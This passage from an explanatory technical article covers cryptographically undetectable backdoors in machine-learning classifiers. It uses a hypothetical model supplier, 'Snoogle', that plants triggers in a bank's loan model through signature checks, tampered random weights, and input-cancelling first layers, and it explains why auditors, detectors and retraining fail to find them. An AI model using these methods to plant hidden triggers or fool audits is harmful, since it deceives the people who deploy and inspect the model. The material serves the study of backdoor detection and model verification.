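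- Activate takes an application x and the backdoor key, and returns a slightly altered application x′ on which g makes the opposite decision.

In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and g(x′) = −g(x), where γ is the largest change the attacker allows. In a second version, for models that output a score between −1 and 1, the attacker also chooses which extreme the score should move to.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient auditor who can only send queries, the difference

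|Pr[auditor answers "backdoored" after querying g] − Pr[auditor answers "backdoored" after querying h]|

is negligible. This must hold whatever data the classifiers learn from, and the auditor may choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The standard of comparison is always Train, so if honest training gives a poor classifier, Snoogle's only has to be equally poor.

### A checksum in the loan classifier

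The simplest version needs no cryptography. Snoogle divides the bits of the application into n groups and picks a secret random bit for each group. A group passes if its secret bit is 1 and it contains an odd number of ones, or if its secret bit is 0 and it contains an even number. If every group passes, the classifier outputs the value of one particular bit of the application as its decision. Otherwise it outputs its usual decision.

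Suppose an application is 1011 0010 1100, in three groups of four bits, and the secret string is 101. The groups contain three, one and two ones, so their parities are odd, odd and even. Only the first group matches the secret string. Snoogle flips the last bit of the second and third groups, and the application becomes 1011 0011 1101, which passes.

With three groups, one application in eight would pass by accident. With 128 groups, the chance is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. A bank that sent a million test applications a second for twelve days would make about 10^12 queries, and its chance of triggering the backdoor even once would be at most 3 × 10^−27. Choosing the applications cleverly does not help, because until one passes, every answer is the same as the clean classifier's and reveals nothing about the secret string. Extra computing power does not help either, because the bound depends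 only on the number of queries and needs no unproven assumption.

Snoogle needs to flip at most one bit per group. With 128 groups, that is at most 128 bits, and about 64 on average, plus the bit that holds the decision.

A neural network can run this check because any circuit of logic gates has an equivalent network of the same depth. Snoogle places the check beside the original classifier and adds a final gate that selects between their outputs.

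The checksum has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the weights can find the check and the secret string. And anyone who sees enough altered applications can work out the pattern and use it on new ones. In the small example, a person who knows the groups can read 101 from the altered application. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that a fixed password has the same weaknesses.

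### Replacing the checksum with a signature

In the full construction, Snoogle treats each application as three parts. The bulk of it is w, a single bit y holds the decision that Snoogle wants, and σ is a set of n bits with room for a signature. The backdoored classifier works as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature on w and y, output the decision in y.
- Otherwise, output what the original classifier would have output.

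The backdoor key is the secret signing key, and the network contains only the public key. To alter an application, Snoogle sets y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. Because the signature covers y, nobody who intercepts the application can change the decision.

In the toy signature scheme from the first section, with public key 55, the signature for the hash 13 is 7. If an application's w and y have the hash 13, Snoogle writes 7 into the spare bits, and the classifier approves the loan. A second applicant whose hash is 8 cannot copy the 7, because it is valid only for the hash 13. That applicant needs the signature 2, which only Snoogle could work out if the public key were of realistic size.

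The change is slight because the signature occupies only minor details. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, so Snoogle changes at most 513 bits, including y. If the application includes a scanned payslip of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, Snoogle would change at most about 0.3% of them, each by one brightness step out of 255.

A short form does not have this much room. If Snoogle used only the last bit of each of 20 numbers, the check would be 20 bits long, and a bank that tried a million random applications would have about a 61% chance of passing it at least once. The attack therefore suits images and long documents better than a typical loan form.

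Snoogle adds the check to a finished classifier, so it needs no training data and no retraining. Anyone who passes on someone else's model could do the same.

### Why detecting the backdoor means forging a signature

The original and backdoored classifiers give the same answer to every query that lacks a valid signature. An auditor can therefore tell them apart only by sending a query that contains one. This means that a forger could use a successful auditor as a tool:

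1. The forger receives a public key but not the secret key.
2. The forger trains an honest classifier and adds a check for signatures under that public key.
3. The forger lets the auditor query the result, and tests every query for a valid signature.
4. If a query passes, the forger has a forged signature.

Suppose the auditor labels 51% of backdoored classifiers and 50% of clean ones as backdoored. The auditor must then send a valid signature in at least 1% of the games with a backdoored classifier, so the forger succeeds at least 1% of the time. But if the scheme is unforgeable, an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of success, so the auditor's advantage must be negligible too.

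The theorem requires only that one-way functions exist, because any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call this the minimal cryptographic assumption.

The forger in this argument knows everything in the classifier, including the public key, so the proof also applies to an inspector who has all the weights. The inspector may recognise the signature check, but still cannot find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Testers are in the same position with Christiano's model and RSA-2048. Snoogle, however, can turn any application into a trigger on the day it delivers the classifier.

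### What the bank learns from the triggers it catches

The bank's fraud team may eventually collect some of Snoogle's altered applications. A backdoor is non-replicable if having these applications does not help anyone who lacks the key make new ones.

The precise definition of a non-replicable backdoor has to account for adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that makes a model get them wrong. Ordinary training often leaves many of these, so people can fool many classifiers without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare two attackers. Both have the classifier, but the second can also choose applications and ask Snoogle to alter them. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker's chance of producing a new adversarial example is at most negligibly higher than the first's. An application that Snoogle altered does not count as new, even if the attacker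 pairs it with a different "original".

The signature backdoor meets this definition because the second attacker would have to forge a signature to make a new example that contains a valid one, and forgery is infeasible. The scheme must also rule out new signatures on old messages, because a second signature on an application that Snoogle had already signed would be a new trigger.

If the example contains no valid signature, the attacker has found an ordinary weakness in the classifier, which they could have done without Snoogle's help. They could have generated their own key pair, put the new public key into a copy of the classifier, and signed the altered applications themselves. An ordinary weakness does not depend on the key, so it would work on Snoogle's version too.

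Non-replicable triggers can still be replayed. If the bank resubmits a caught application exactly as it arrived, it will get the same decision again.

The definition does not specify how much the backdoor key helps an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples. If the bank's classifier is easy to fool, a clever applicant may not need Snoogle's help. The key is most useful when honest training would have produced a classifier with no adversarial examples. In that case, the backdoor allows a small change to flip the decision on any application, but only someone with the key can find that change.

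### Accuracy and robustness tests

The bank's held-out records come from customers who do not know the signing key. If the backdoored classifier's accuracy on these records differed noticeably from the original's, the bank could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. The theorem rules this out, so the two accuracies can differ only negligibly. The same reasoning applies to anything else the bank can measure by sending queries, such as the error rate for a particular group of customers.

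A backdoor that queries cannot detect also undermines tests of robustness. Suppose a certifier queries a classifier and certifies it as robust if it concludes that no small change to an input can flip a decision. If the certifier approves a robust classifier, it must approve Snoogle's backdoored version almost as often, even though Snoogle can flip every decision with a small change. If the certifier also reads the weights, this holds only if the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

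Signatures can also protect a classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier designed a task in which legitimate inputs carry signatures that the classifier checks. Adversarial examples may still exist in this task, but no efficient attacker can find them.

### Does the backdoor survive further training?

The bank might continue training the classifier on its own recent records before using it. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. A weight stays the same if tiny changes to it don't affect the error.

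The weights in the signature check are usually of this kind. None of the bank's records contains a valid signature, so the check outputs 0 for all of them. Suppose the check ends in a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when its input reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise, or in a ReLU, which outputs 0 for every negative input. A tiny change to a weight inside the check then leaves the output at 0. Training can therefore improve the rest of the classifier while leaving the backdoor intact.

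Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, more generally, anyone can rebuild a network so that gradient descent does not change it. They place three copies of the network side by side and add a gate that outputs the majority answer. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same. The gate adds the three answers and compares the total with 1.5. When the copies agree, the total is always 0 or 3, so moving the cut-off slightly does not change the output either. Because no small change to a single weight affects the output, gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

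This proof assumes the network consists of threshold gates, which output exactly 0 or 1. If the copies produced graded scores instead, a change in one copy could shift the total and affect the final answer. A network made entirely of threshold gates is hard to train by gradient descent even without the copies, because a tiny change to a weight almost never flips a gate's output.

The proof also assumes that the training objective depends only on the network's answers. The theorem therefore does not cover weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls weights towards zero whatever the answers are. It also does not cover other defences, such as adding noise to the inputs.

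A bank would also become suspicious if no amount of training changed its classifier. Snoogle would do better to protect only the signature check and let the rest of the network learn normally.

### An implementation on photographs

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. They tested its accuracy with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on two public sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories, 32 × 32 pixels) and ImageNet (a thousand categories, larger images).

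They used two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A Dilithium2 signature is 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. This is too long to fit in a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 colour values, so they tried Dilithium2 only on ImageNet.

The table gives the percentage of altered images that each classifier labelled correctly. For the middle column of results, the researchers put the signature in the wrong place, so the check rejected it.

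| Images | Signature scheme | Clean classifier | Backdoored, signature not accepted | Backdoored, signature accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The backdoor did not change accuracy on inputs without a valid signature, as the theory predicts. When inputs carried a valid signature, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the backdoor is designed to move the answer away from the correct label.

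The backdoor was also slow, taking up to 25.8 times as long to extract and check a Dilithium2 signature as ResNet-18 normally needed to classify an ImageNet image. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues suggest reducing it by extracting the signature in parallel. The check has to run on every image, signed or not, so a bank that knew how fast such a classifier should be might notice the delay. The formal definition does not rule this out, because it covers only the answers an auditor receives, not how long they take.

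Ngo and colleagues also used signature checks to protect a model's owner. In one test, the owner chose false labels for 100 images of handwritten digits. With valid signatures, both models tested gave all 100 false labels. Without them, the CIFAR-10 model gave 14% of the false labels and the ImageNet model gave none. An owner could use this test to show that a rival service was running a stolen copy.

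In another test, the model gave useful answers only to users with a valid key. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.26% for these users and 9.91%, about chance, for everyone else. Both uses require that outsiders can only query the model, since a thief with the whole model could remove the check. The ownership test also fails if the thief trains a new model on the stolen one's answers.

### Inputs that are not bits

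The security proof treats every input as a string of bits, but neural networks calculate with real numbers. In the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir pointed out that a network might accept a "signature" containing numbers other than 0 and 1, even if nobody can forge a valid one. An auditor who found such an input could trigger the backdoor without breaking the signature scheme.

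In a related attack, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built the standard cipher AES as a neural network in the most natural way, and recovered its secret key every time by sending input values other than 0 and 1. They also found a way to repair such networks with little extra computation, and proved that it works if the network calculates with exact real numbers.

But computers round numbers. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) used this rounding to recover the full 128-bit secret key from the repaired version of AES-128. They blocked the attack by adding another input filter, but nobody has yet proved that the whole design is secure with rounded numbers.

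These attacks extract a secret key from the network, whereas Snoogle's classifier contains only a public key. They show that a proof about bits may not hold for a network that calculates with real numbers, but they do not show that anyone can fool a signature check. The problem could arise if an auditor can feed numbers directly into the network, but not if the bank's software accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixel values are whole numbers.

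### What a reader of the weights can see

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the network, and they acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it is backdoored. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as easy to discover by inspecting the weights. An inspector could look for a second circuit beside the classifier and a gate that chooses between their outputs. The check should be even easier to find in the version that Ngo and colleagues built, where it is a separate component. An inspector who finds the check could remove it or reject the model.

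Signature schemes based on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, could make the check less conspicuous. A network only four layers deep can verify these signatures, so the check would fit beside a deep classifier without adding any layers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such a network to look more natural, but they could not prove that an inspector would miss the check. Their white-box undetectable backdoors tamper with the random numbers used in training instead of using signatures, and therefore lose non-replicability.

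## Can a backdoor stay hidden from someone who reads every weight?

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to plant a backdoor without adding a circuit that an inspector could find. Snoogle runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers the procedure needs. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient auditor can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even one who has all the weights and the training data.

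### A random layer and a trained one

The construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with two layers of weights. The trainer fills the first layer with random numbers, and training adjusts only the second layer.

Suppose a loan application is a list x of d numbers. Each unit in the first layer has its own list g of d random weights, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a random shift b between 0 and 1. The unit multiplies each number in x by the matching weight and adds up the products, which gives the total ⟨g, x⟩. Its output, called a feature, is

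cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

The cosine goes through one full cycle whenever ⟨g, x⟩ rises by 1. The second layer multiplies each feature by a trained weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "approve" and a negative score means "refuse". Although only the second layer is trained, a network with enough random features can match kernel methods, a family of classifiers that require more computation.

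### How the key flips every feature

Snoogle first chooses a secret list of d numbers, most of them zero, as its backdoor key. It draws each first-layer weight vector g so that ⟨g, key⟩ is very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 7.5. It then trains the second layer honestly.

Snoogle changes a decision by adding the key to the application. This adds ⟨g, key⟩ to each unit's total, which shifts each cosine by an odd number of half cycles and flips its sign. Every feature therefore changes sign, and so does the score.

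The table shows a tiny network with the key (1, 2) and every shift b set to 0. The original application is (1, 0), so the altered one is (2, 2).

| First-layer weights g | ⟨g, key⟩ | Feature for (1, 0) | Feature for (2, 2) | Trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | −0.309 | 0.309 | −1 |
| (−0.9, 0.2) | −0.5 | 0.809 | −0.809 | −2 |
| (1.1, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.809 | −0.809 | 1 |

The network rejects the original application because its score is 0.309 − 1.618 + 0.809 = −0.5, and approves the altered one because its score is +0.5.

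The flip does not depend on the trained weights, so the key would still work if the bank retrained the second layer on its own records or trained it with a method meant to resist adversarial examples. The proof excludes only scores extremely close to zero, because ⟨g, key⟩ is not exactly half an odd number.

The key needs to change only a small fraction of the input. If the application is a scan of 100 × 100 pixels, a key could change 100 of the 10,000 values by about 2 each, on the scale the network uses.

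### Why the altered weights look random

Each unit's list of weights is a point in d-dimensional space. Honest lists form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Snoogle's lists form the same cloud cut into thin parallel layers, one for each permitted value of ⟨g, key⟩. Cryptographers call this arrangement "Gaussian pancakes".

For a key that changes 100 values by about 2 each, the layers are 0.05 apart, so about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre. Viewed along almost any direction other than the key's, they blur into an ordinary bell curve. Even along the key's direction, the mean and variance match those of a bell curve to more than 3,000 decimal places, so spectral methods, which look for directions with unusual variance, find nothing. An inspector would have to find the key first, and could then confirm the layers with a few multiplications.

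Finding the layers is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where each y is a list of bell-curve numbers. Either every z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a number that sets the spacing of the layers, and e is a small random error. "Mod 1" means adding or subtracting whole numbers until the result is between 0 and 1. The solver must identify which kind of pairs it received.

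Snoogle takes its weights from the lists y whose z is close to 1/2, and its key is γ times s. To make the key sparse, Snoogle puts the 100 entries of each list at secret positions in a list of 10,000 and fills the other positions with ordinary random numbers.

A solver could use a successful auditor to find out where some lists of unknown origin came from. The solver would use the lists as a network's first layer, train the second layer honestly, and infer the lists' origin from the auditor's verdict on the network. The training data cannot help the auditor, because the solver could supply that too.

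Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that solving CLWE is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. A lattice is a grid of points, and a short vector connects two nearby ones. Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently in hundreds. An auditor who could reliably detect Snoogle's backdoor could therefore also solve this problem, which is central to cryptography.

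A proof of correct training alone would not protect the bank either. Snoogle could prove cryptographically that it ran exactly the agreed program on exactly the agreed data, and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. The bank would also have to verify that Snoogle generated those numbers honestly.

### One trigger reveals the key

Unlike a signature backdoor, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after Snoogle alters it can subtract the original from the altered version to find the key. In the small example, (2, 2) − (1, 0) gives the key (1, 2), which then works on every other application.

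Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They considered using program obfuscation to hide the signature check, but found its usual guarantee too weak. The guarantee is that two obfuscated programs are hard to tell apart if they give the same output on every input, and a backdoored network's output differs from a clean one's on some inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues later used obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a wider class of networks. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest networks these are compared with must also contain obfuscated circuits.

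It is also unknown whether the random-feature backdoor would survive in a network whose layers are all trained. Most modern networks start with random weights, which training then changes many times. This could destroy the relationship between the weights and the key.

### An attacker without the key can do better

Bogdanov and colleagues report a more basic problem that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed in the CLWE backdoor. An attacker without the key can do better than Snoogle can with it. A backdoor's strength compares what the key holder can do with the best that an efficient attacker can do without the key. A strength above one means the key gives an advantage, but the CLWE backdoor's strength is below one.

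For example, in the small network above, an applicant who raises the second number from 0 to 0.5 scores about 1.14 and gets approved. This change is much smaller than adding the key and requires no secret.

Large networks of this kind are just as sensitive. A random step of length 1 typically shifts ⟨g, x⟩ by about 1, which is a full cycle of the cosine. The features then take values almost unrelated to the old ones, so the new score is about as likely to be positive as negative. An attacker who tries a few random steps will probably flip the decision, and Snoogle's key, with length 20, is 20 times as long as each of these steps. In a scan with 10,000 values, a step of length 1 changes each value by only about 0.01.

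This classifier can be fooled by a change much smaller than √d, which is 100 for this scan. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their key makes a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples need, which they put at roughly √d. That figure comes from general theorems, which guarantee that a change of about that size is enough to fool any non-trivial classifier, but a particular classifier may need much less.

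The criticism does not affect the proof of undetectability. Snoogle can still tamper with the network without leaving evidence that an efficient auditor could find. It also knows in advance that its change will work, whereas an attacker without the key needs either the weights or several attempts. This advantage matters if the bank accepts only one application per person. But the construction does not show that a trainer can secretly gain a power over the network that nobody else has. Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own backdoor to give the trainer that power.

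### Extra variance in a ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues' second white-box construction uses random ReLU units. Each unit outputs ⟨g, x⟩ if that value is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages these outputs and approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold chosen from the training data.

Snoogle again alters only the random weights. It picks a secret direction ν, a vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries, and makes the weights vary more along ν than in other directions. Their covariance changes from I to I + θννᵀ, so the variance along ν is 1 + θ instead of 1. To use the backdoor, Snoogle adds λν to the application, where λ sets the size of the change. This spreads out the units' totals. The ReLU replaces negative totals with 0, so a wider spread raises the average output.

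For an ordinary input of length 1, the totals have a variance of about 1 and the average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.40. With θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, the variance rises to about 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5 and the average output to 1.52. This increase turns a refusal into an approval, but the backdoor cannot turn an approval into a refusal.

To detect the tampering, an auditor has to find the direction with extra variance. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), but with 10,000 units of 10,000 weights each, PCA finds a direction with a variance of about 4 even in pure noise, so a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out. If Snoogle's direction used only 100 of the 10,000 positions, an auditor who knew which ones could examine those alone. Pure noise there would give a variance of at most about 1.2, so 1.5 would stand out. An auditor who doesn't know the positions faces the sparse PCA problem,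 which here means finding the direction among more than 10^241 possible sets of positions.

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, planted clique. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends. The largest group whose members are all friends with one another will probably have about 21 people. If someone secretly picks 60 people and makes them all friends, the network contains a group that chance would almost never produce. Yet no known efficient algorithm can reliably detect a planted group that is much smaller than the square root of the number of people.

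Planted clique is easier than lattice problems appear to be. An auditor could detect a planted clique by checking every group of 25 people, since a purely random network of this size almost certainly has no group of 25 who are all friends. There are about 6 × 10^74 groups to check, far too many in practice, but the number grows much more slowly than an exponential as the network gets larger.

The guarantee for the ReLU construction is also weaker than the one for CLWE. Eggen and colleagues note that the auditor's advantage tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An advantage of one percentage point would be almost useless against a single model, but over tens of thousands of models from the same firm it could be enough to show that the firm was cheating.

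The key is of little use here as well, because an honest network of this kind responds mainly to the length of its input. Multiplying the whole application by 3.8 also raises the average to 1.52, and it moves the application a distance of 2.8, slightly less than Snoogle's 3. Goldwasser and colleagues used this construction to show that their method also works with a different kind of network and a different assumption, and they did not try to optimise it.

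### What this means for robustness certificates

The signature backdoor defeats certifiers who can only send queries, and a white-box undetectable backdoor could also defeat those who read the weights. Suppose an ideal training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and Snoogle had a white-box undetectable backdoor for this method. Every input to Snoogle's classifier would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish the classifier from a robust one.

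A certifier that never approved a classifier with adversarial examples would therefore have to reject nearly all robust classifiers too. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the argument covers any robust training method, including ones not yet invented.

However, the argument needs a backdoor that works with the robust method. The random-feature backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights, but even honestly trained random-feature networks have adversarial examples, because a short random step often flips their decisions. The argument would therefore apply to certifiers who read the weights only if somebody found a suitable backdoor.

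### From random networks to trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to achieve white-box undetectability in the kinds of classifier people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an already trained image classifier, like those on the public repository Hugging Face. The attack adds a faint signal along sparse secret directions in the final layers, then hides it with random noise. A small change to an image acts as the trigger, making the classifier put the image in a category the attacker chose.

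Distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise added is provably at least as hard as sparse PCA. The noise alone does not change the classifier's answer if the top category's score is far enough above the others.

Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison with a noisy model. Ordinary training does not produce weights with this noise, so an auditor might detect the noise even if they could not detect the signal beneath it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should not reject a harmless model, and that a model with only the noise is harmless. This is a reasonable definition of a false alarm, but if few honest publishers add such noise, a repository could accept some false alarms and reject every model that has it.

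Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and on two other datasets, one of house numbers and one of traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time for the small network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for the transformer.

They also ran three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a category that the network will output after an unusually small change to the image. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features instead, and UNICORN searches both. The detectors' average advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. This shows only that these three detectors did poorly, whereas the theorem concerns every efficient detector.

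The accuracy results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. The backdoored classifiers lost 1.5 to about 8 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. If the noise alone leaves the answers unchanged, an auditor who knows the original classifier's accuracy could detect the backdoor from this loss. If the noise causes the loss, the noisy model is not equivalent to the original. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it may give little protection at the sizes tested. A standard ResNet-18, for instance, passes only 512 numbers to its final layer.

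Eggen and colleagues use directions that the network has already learned. A classifier that can tell cats from dogs must represent the difference somewhere in its internal values. The attacker finds such a direction, strengthens the network's response to it, and looks for a small change to the image that pushes the internal values along it. Only the output layer's weights differ from the clean model's.

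The attack had a consistently high success rate on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, with both ordinary photographs and medical images, and almost no effect on accuracy for clean images. None of the five defences tested stopped the backdoor without making the model unusable. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, try to reconstruct triggers. The other three alter the weights: pruning followed by retraining, clipping large weights and adding noise.

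Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. Detecting it means deciding which of two distributions the weights came from, and they assume that the auditor knows neither distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition assumes a stronger auditor, who knows the honest training procedure and can run it. Nobody has ruled out that an auditor with similar data could detect the backdoor by training many clean ResNet18 models and studying their output layers.

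### Does the 2026 lattice attack expose these backdoors?

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for certain lattice problems. The algorithm does not break CLWE, because it applies only to some structured lattices, while CLWE's security depends on lattices in general.

A structured lattice has a repeating pattern that reduces the storage it needs. The kind that the algorithm attacks is built from square blocks of numbers. Each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. A block with 256 rows can therefore be stored as 256 numbers instead of 65,536. The algorithm exploits this pattern, which an arbitrary lattice does not have.

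Anyone who could solve CLWE could find short vectors in every lattice, including structured ones. But a fast method for structured lattices would not necessarily solve CLWE, so it might not help an auditor find Snoogle's key.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the results in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It reported that Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on those that use either structured or unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also wrote that the unstructured problems were apparently still unbroken, though he no longer considered the structured ones hard for quantum computers.

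The new algorithm is quasi-polynomial, meaning its running time grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n is 1,024, n raised to the power log₂ n is 2^100, whereas 2^n is 2^1024. An auditor limited to polynomial time could not run such an algorithm on large enough problems, even with a quantum computer. A similar algorithm for CLWE would therefore not make the undetectability theorems false, but it would make them much less reassuring.

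The attack is also far from practical against the structured lattices in current standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack gains its advantage only when the repeating blocks are extremely large, while the standards use blocks of size 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

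The Dilithium2 version of Ngo and colleagues' signature backdoor for photographs is the most directly affected of the backdoors described so far. An auditor who could forge Dilithium2 signatures could produce the trigger. The US standard ML-DSA is based on the Dilithium family and uses structured lattices, but CIRG estimates that the current attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even its smallest version.

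## Can a backdoor be hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power?

For one family of deep networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that an auditor can barely detect even with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues proved this in a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The CLWE backdoor and the one that Choudhary and colleagues planted in trained image classifiers stay hidden only from auditors with limited computing power. Unlike the CLWE backdoor, the new one also gives the key holder an ability that nobody else has.

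The earlier backdoors let Snoogle get a very different output by making a small change to an input, while this one keeps the output almost the same when Snoogle makes a change that ought to affect it.

### A change that the first layer cancels

The backdoor key is a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Snoogle uses the key by adding it to an input x. The table shows a first layer with four inputs and two units, where z is (1, −1, −1, 1) and x is (120, 45, 200, 80). As before, each unit's total is the weighted sum of its inputs.

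| First-layer weights | Total for x | Total for x + z | Total for x + (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.83, 1.21, −0.46, −0.07) | 56.45 | 56.46 | 57.96 |
| (−0.52, 0.38, 0.65, 1.54) | 207.90 | 207.89 | 209.95 |

Adding 1 to every input shifts the totals by 1.51 and 2.05, but adding the key, which also changes every input by 1, shifts them by only 0.01. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for x and x + z. This holds for every x because the shift depends only on the key and the weights.

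Suppose a network monitors a thousand sensors in a factory and raises an alarm when its output moves away from normal. Someone with the key could shift every reading without setting off the alarm. In a large network, the cancellation can be so precise that even adding 50 times the key, which shifts the totals 50 times as far, makes no visible difference.

Two different inputs x and x′ are a δ-colliding pair for a model M if the distance between their outputs is at most δ:

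‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The backdoor's strength is the smallest output distance an efficient attacker can achieve without the key, divided by the largest output distance between any x and x + z. If outsiders can get two outputs to within 0.1 of each other at best, and Snoogle can always get them to within 0.001, the strength is 100. In the small network above, the key gives no advantage because an outsider can try all 16 patterns of signs.

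### Choosing the key before the weights

Finding a good key for a given set of weights is hard, but choosing weights to suit a given key is easy. Snoogle proceeds as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each entry of z.
2. For each first-layer unit, pick a target total very close to zero.
3. Draw the unit's weights at random from a bell curve, then correct them so that their total with z equals the target.
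4. Train the rest of the network honestly.

For example, suppose Snoogle draws the weights (0.93, 1.11, −0.56, 0.03) and the target is 0.01. The weights' total with the key is 0.41, so the excess is 0.40, or 0.10 per weight. Snoogle subtracts 0.10 from the first and fourth weights and adds 0.10 to the second and third, where the key is −1. This gives the first row of the table.

The correction shrinks as the layer grows. With a million inputs, it typically changes each weight by about 0.001, while a typical weight is around 1.

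The corrected layers still differ slightly from honest ones. Many keys may suit the same layer, and Snoogle is more likely to produce layers with more suitable keys. If one layer has 110 suitable keys and another has 100, the procedure favours the first by 10% compared with an honest draw. Most of the proof shows that the number of suitable keys varies little between layers.

This is easier to show for lattice-based hash functions, because their algebraic symmetry keeps the number of solutions nearly constant. A neural network calculates with real numbers and lacks that symmetry. Bogdanov and colleagues found that most of the variation in the number of solutions comes from pairs of candidate keys that agree in about half their entries. Each pair has a tiny effect, but there are enormously many of them.

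### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem places three constraints on the network.

First, the network's initial layer must turn n inputs into a smaller number m of weighted sums, using weights drawn at random from a bell curve and never changed by training. Random layers like this are an established way to shrink data because they roughly preserve the distances between points. The theorem does not cover most modern networks, including language models, because their initial layer is trained. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other kinds of random compressing layer would also work.

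Second, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If g stands for all the later layers together, there must be positive numbers α and β such that, for any two lists of totals u and v,

α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.

The upper limit keeps the outputs for x and x + z close together. The lower limit stops the later layers from creating new collisions, which an outsider might find. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.

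This rules out the ordinary ReLU, which erases the differences between negative totals. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number such as 0.01, is acceptable. The later layers also cannot compress, so the network must output at least m numbers. A loan classifier with a single score would need a first layer that reduced the whole application to one random total, which would make it almost useless. The constraint suits embedding models better, which turn an image or document into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with others.

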